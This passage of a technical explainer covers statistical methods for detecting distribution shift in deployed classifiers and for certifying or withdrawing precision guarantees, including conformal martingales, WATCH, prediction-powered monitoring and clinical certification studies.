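Labels often arrive late, so it helps to watch the inputs too. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give each new image a score, such as a classifier's uncertainty, and rank it against a fixed set of reference scores. A score higher than 900 out of 1,000 reference scores has a rank p of 0.9. Without a shift, the average rank is close to 0.5. The gambler bets that it has moved up or down, and each image multiplies the wealth by

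1 + κ · (η · (p − 0.5) − |η| · w)

where η is the direction and size of the bet, κ is a scaling constant, and w allows for the fact that the reference set is only a sample. Statisticians call the wealth from such bets a conformal martingale, and the version with a fixed reference set a conditional one. In older versions, which rank each new score among all the scores so far, shifted images gradually enter the comparison set and start to look normal.

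At 95% confidence, a standard bound gives w ≈ 0.043 with 1,000 reference images and 0.136 with 100. The gambler can expect to gain only if the average rank moves by more than w, so a small reference set makes small shifts hard to detect. The test can also miss a shift that raises half of the scores and lowers the other half, because the average rank may not move.

To limit losses before the shift, the method divides its initial wealth among gamblers, one for each possible starting time, and each gambler bets nothing until its starting time. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and Liu and colleagues prove that no test with a permanent limit on false alarms can avoid this growth.

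One test of the method used 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs followed by images with ImageNet-C's most severe corruptions. The score was a vision transformer's uncertainty. With 1,000 reference images and a 5% limit on false alarms, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier conditional martingale.

This test can raise an alarm even when accuracy hasn't fallen. Pathology embeddings usually reveal which hospital an image came from, so a monitor based on them would probably flag any new hospital, even if the head still worked well there.

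### Ignoring harmless changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two tests to avoid needless alarms. The main one is a betting test on scores computed from the true label, such as the gap between a predicted and an actual value, so it needs a label for every observation. The other test uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts weighting the calibration examples so that they resemble the new inputs. If the weights correct for the shift, the main test raises no alarm.

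An alarm from the main test means that the relation between inputs and labels has changed (concept shift), or that the inputs have moved too far for the weights to correct (extreme covariate shift). If the input test has also detected a change, extreme covariate shift is the likely cause. Otherwise, concept shift is more likely, although the input test could have missed a change in the inputs.

On medical spending data, a harmless shift triggered an alarm from an ordinary conformal martingale but not from WATCH. On CIFAR-10, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but did when 70% of the images had the strongest change.

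Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detects concept shifts in three tabular datasets. With a 1% limit on false alarms, WATCH's average delay was 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier test that tracks the error rate of prediction sets. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting helps by reducing needless alarms rather than by speeding up detection.

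A looser alarm rule reduced the delay to between 102 and 156 observations. It guarantees only that the first false alarm comes, on average, after at least 20,000 observations, or 100 days for a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day.

Early versions of the paper stated a false theorem. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample and added the missing assumption that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The assumption holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results remain valid.

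### Watching the error rate with fewer labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, raise an alarm only when the average error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. In their experiments, each step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones, and a second model guessed the missing labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

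error = guessed error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − guessed error) on labelled inputs

Suppose the second model's guesses imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 15% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 20%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 15%) = 17%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, but poor guesses do less to reduce the estimate's random variation.

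The method averages the error over the whole period since release, so a late change affects the average slowly. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average doesn't pass 15% until more than 333 steps after the jump, so the alarm would come no earlier even if the error were estimated perfectly.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. The average error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760. With the labelled images alone, it came at about step 800, and a method with no labels raised no alarm. In a second experiment, a language model received harder questions from step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or 530 with labels alone. The guesses therefore saved roughly 40 labels in the first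 experiment and 30 in the second.

| Method | Labels after release | Raises an alarm for | Limit on false alarms | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional conformal martingale | None | Changes in the average rank of a score | 5% | 51 images |
| WATCH | Every observation | Changed relation to labels, or an input shift too large to correct | 1% | 116 to 190 observations |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | 1 input in 16 | Average error above a tolerance | 25% | About 160 and 220 steps after passing the limit |

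The delays can't be used to rank the methods, because they were measured under very different shifts and false-alarm limits. A hospital could run a label-free test on every image and label more images after an alarm. It would still need to label some images routinely, because the test can't detect a change that affects only the diagnosis and not the images.

### Abstaining and certifying again

After an alarm, a system can use selective prediction, answering only when it is confident and sending everything else to a person. A certificate for such a system can guarantee its precision, the share of its answers that are correct. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labels this guarantee requires and what happens when the data change.

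For each group that needs its own guarantee, such as a type of diagnosis, they count the errors E among n labelled answers. If α is the permitted error rate, δ the total chance of a false certificate and J the number of groups, a group gets a certificate when

P(at most E errors in n answers, if the error rate were α) ≤ δ / J

Certifying 90% precision for one group at δ = 0.05 requires at least 29 labelled answers, even if all of them are correct, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. A realistic system makes some errors, so it needs more labels. The table gives the number of labels each group needs for an 80% chance of getting a certificate.

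| Groups | True error rate | Labelled answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups requires fairly little extra test data, but an error rate close to the limit requires much more. If a shift raises the error rate from 5% to 9%, the system may still meet its target, but collecting enough data to show this may be impractical.

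Merging groups combines their labels. In simulations with known error rates, the best merges raised the share of inputs answered under a certificate by 15.7 percentage points over merges that only balanced the number of examples. The gain was 0.5 points when error rates were estimated from limited data, but it rose to 6.0 points when one part of the planning data was used to generate candidate merges and another to choose between them.

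However, efficient merges may make little sense to users. A hospital, for example, shouldn't merge two diagnoses just because the classifier has similar error rates on them. On a dataset of spoken commands, forbidding merges across topics reduced the share of commands answered by 17 to 25 percentage points.

Separate guarantees can also reduce the share of cases that a system answers. With a target of 80% precision, a skin-lesion classifier with 86% accuracy could answer every case under a single overall certificate, but only 72% when each of the seven lesion types was certified separately. With a target of 90%, the shares were 52% and 46%, respectively.

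#### When the data change after certification

Priye and colleagues then simulated two kinds of change affecting a virtual assistant. In one, requests that the assistant wasn't designed to handle rose to 30% of the total. In the other, the requests stayed the same, but a fraction of the confident, correct answers became wrong. The precision target was 90%.

| Change | Response | Precision | Requests answered |
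|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable requests rise to 30% | Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | – |
| Unsuitable requests rise to 30% | Reweight using the true frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Unsuitable requests rise to 30% | Reweight using estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% change in correct answers | Recalibrate with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% change in correct answers | Recalibrate with new labels | – | 0% |

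When the frequencies were known exactly, reweighting corrected for the change in them, but the assistant then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the frequencies were estimated, it missed the target.

Reweighting can't correct for a change in the right answers, because the requests look the same as before. New labels restored precision after a 5% change, with a similar drop in requests answered. After a 10% change, no run produced a certificate, so the assistant abstained on every request.

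Detecting the change in answers was also slow. A monitor that labelled 5% of the requests detected only 11.3% of the 2.5% shifts within 2,000 probes. The 11.3% is presumably the share of simulated runs in which the monitor raised an alarm.

The betting calculation suggests why. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, even the best possible bet raises the natural log of wealth by only about 0.0057 per label on average, so wealth takes about 800 labels to reach 100. If one image in twenty is labelled, the system processes about 16,000 images in that time. Labelling a larger share of images shortens the delay, but a hospital that can't tolerate such errors in the meantime needs a specialist to check every answer.

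#### Watching several thresholds at once

Timans and colleagues run a separate test for each confidence threshold and discard a threshold when its test's wealth reaches the alarm level. A hospital could use this to see whether a stricter threshold would be enough. If few thresholds remain, the model itself probably needs an update.

The false-alarm guarantee holds over time for each threshold separately, but not if a hospital keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best. A new threshold therefore needs its own certificate based on fresh labels.

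### Certificates under a new mix of cases

Two clinical studies of language models show how a certificate can remain valid or fail when the cases change. Both use thresholds that could also be applied to a head's scores, although neither study involves frozen encoders.

In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) certify that a compressed model makes the same accept-or-reject decision as the full one. The compressed model handles cases where its margin is large enough and passes the rest to the full model. They tested 11 models on 2,500 decisions about information extracted from patient records.

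With one threshold for all decisions, the overall disagreement rate stayed within the 5% limit. But one model, OpenBioLLM-70B, disagreed with its full version on 17.4% of its certified rejections. It rejected only about 7% of cases, so these disagreements had little effect on the overall rate.

If the compressed model's acceptances disagree with the full model's decisions 2% of the time, the overall disagreement rate is 3.1% when 7% of decisions are rejections, but 9.7% when half are. In a stress test by Lazem and Teahan, changing the mix of decisions could push the overall certificate past its limit, while separate certificates for acceptances and rejections stayed within it. Where the evidence was too weak to certify rejections, as for OpenBioLLM-70B, the compressed model passed all of them to the full model.

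This method guarantees only that the compressed model agrees with the full model, so it can repeat the full model's mistakes. It could still be useful for a hospital that compresses an encoder to run it on cheaper hardware, since compression changes the weights and so invalidates the old certificate.

Certifying each decision separately doesn't protect against every change in disease rates. In the earlier pneumonia example, a certificate issued during the outbreak could guarantee that at least 75% of positive results are correct, but this would be false once the outbreak ended. As with conformal prediction, certifying each true class separately avoids this problem under pure label shift.

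*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for finding errors in machine-written medical summaries. One threshold flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support, and a pair of thresholds picks out important source sentences that the summary left out. The target was a miss rate of at most 15%, measured as the share of summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence in the first case and the average share of omissions not found in the second.

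They then transferred the omission thresholds between five datasets without recalibrating them. The error stayed within the target in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the remaining one. The error on the original datasets was only 2% to 10%, which left a large safety margin that offset most of the effect of the shift.

A change in document length caused a larger failure. Thresholds for detecting false sentences, set on short hospital discharge records, missed at least one in 17.5% of summaries of long records, probably because longer documents offer more chances for error. Bedi and colleagues note that their formal guarantee covers none of these transfers and recommend recalibrating for each new setting. Their method for detecting omissions needs at least 19 documents to certify anything at this target with 95% confidence, and using more documents reduces the number of sentences clinicians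 have to review.

### When to withdraw a certificate

It is best to agree on the responses before release, because people may be reluctant to switch off a system that appears to work.

| Trigger | Response | Certificate affected |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder weights, numerical precision, image preparation or hardware | Withdraw, recompute and retest every head | All certificates for the old system |
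| New head or decision threshold | Recalculate margins and accuracy for that head | That head's prediction and accuracy guarantees; the embedding certificate stands |
| Image outside the permitted conditions | Abstain and refer it to a specialist | Population guarantees don't cover the image |
| Alarm from a label-free monitor | Label a random sample and have specialists check answers until the results arrive | Accuracy, precision and conformal guarantees, suspended until checked |
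| Disease rates outside the stated range | Reweight if the new rates are known, otherwise recalibrate | Overall accuracy and precision; error rates within each true class can stand under pure label shift |
| Error-rate alarm with no sign of a change in the images | Check the diagnostic definition, then recalibrate with new labels | Every guarantee that involves labels; embedding stability stands |
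| Too few labels to certify a group again | Abstain on that group | That group's guarantee, withdrawn |
| Routine labels stop arriving | Set a deadline, then treat the guarantee as expired | Every population guarantee that relies on those labels |
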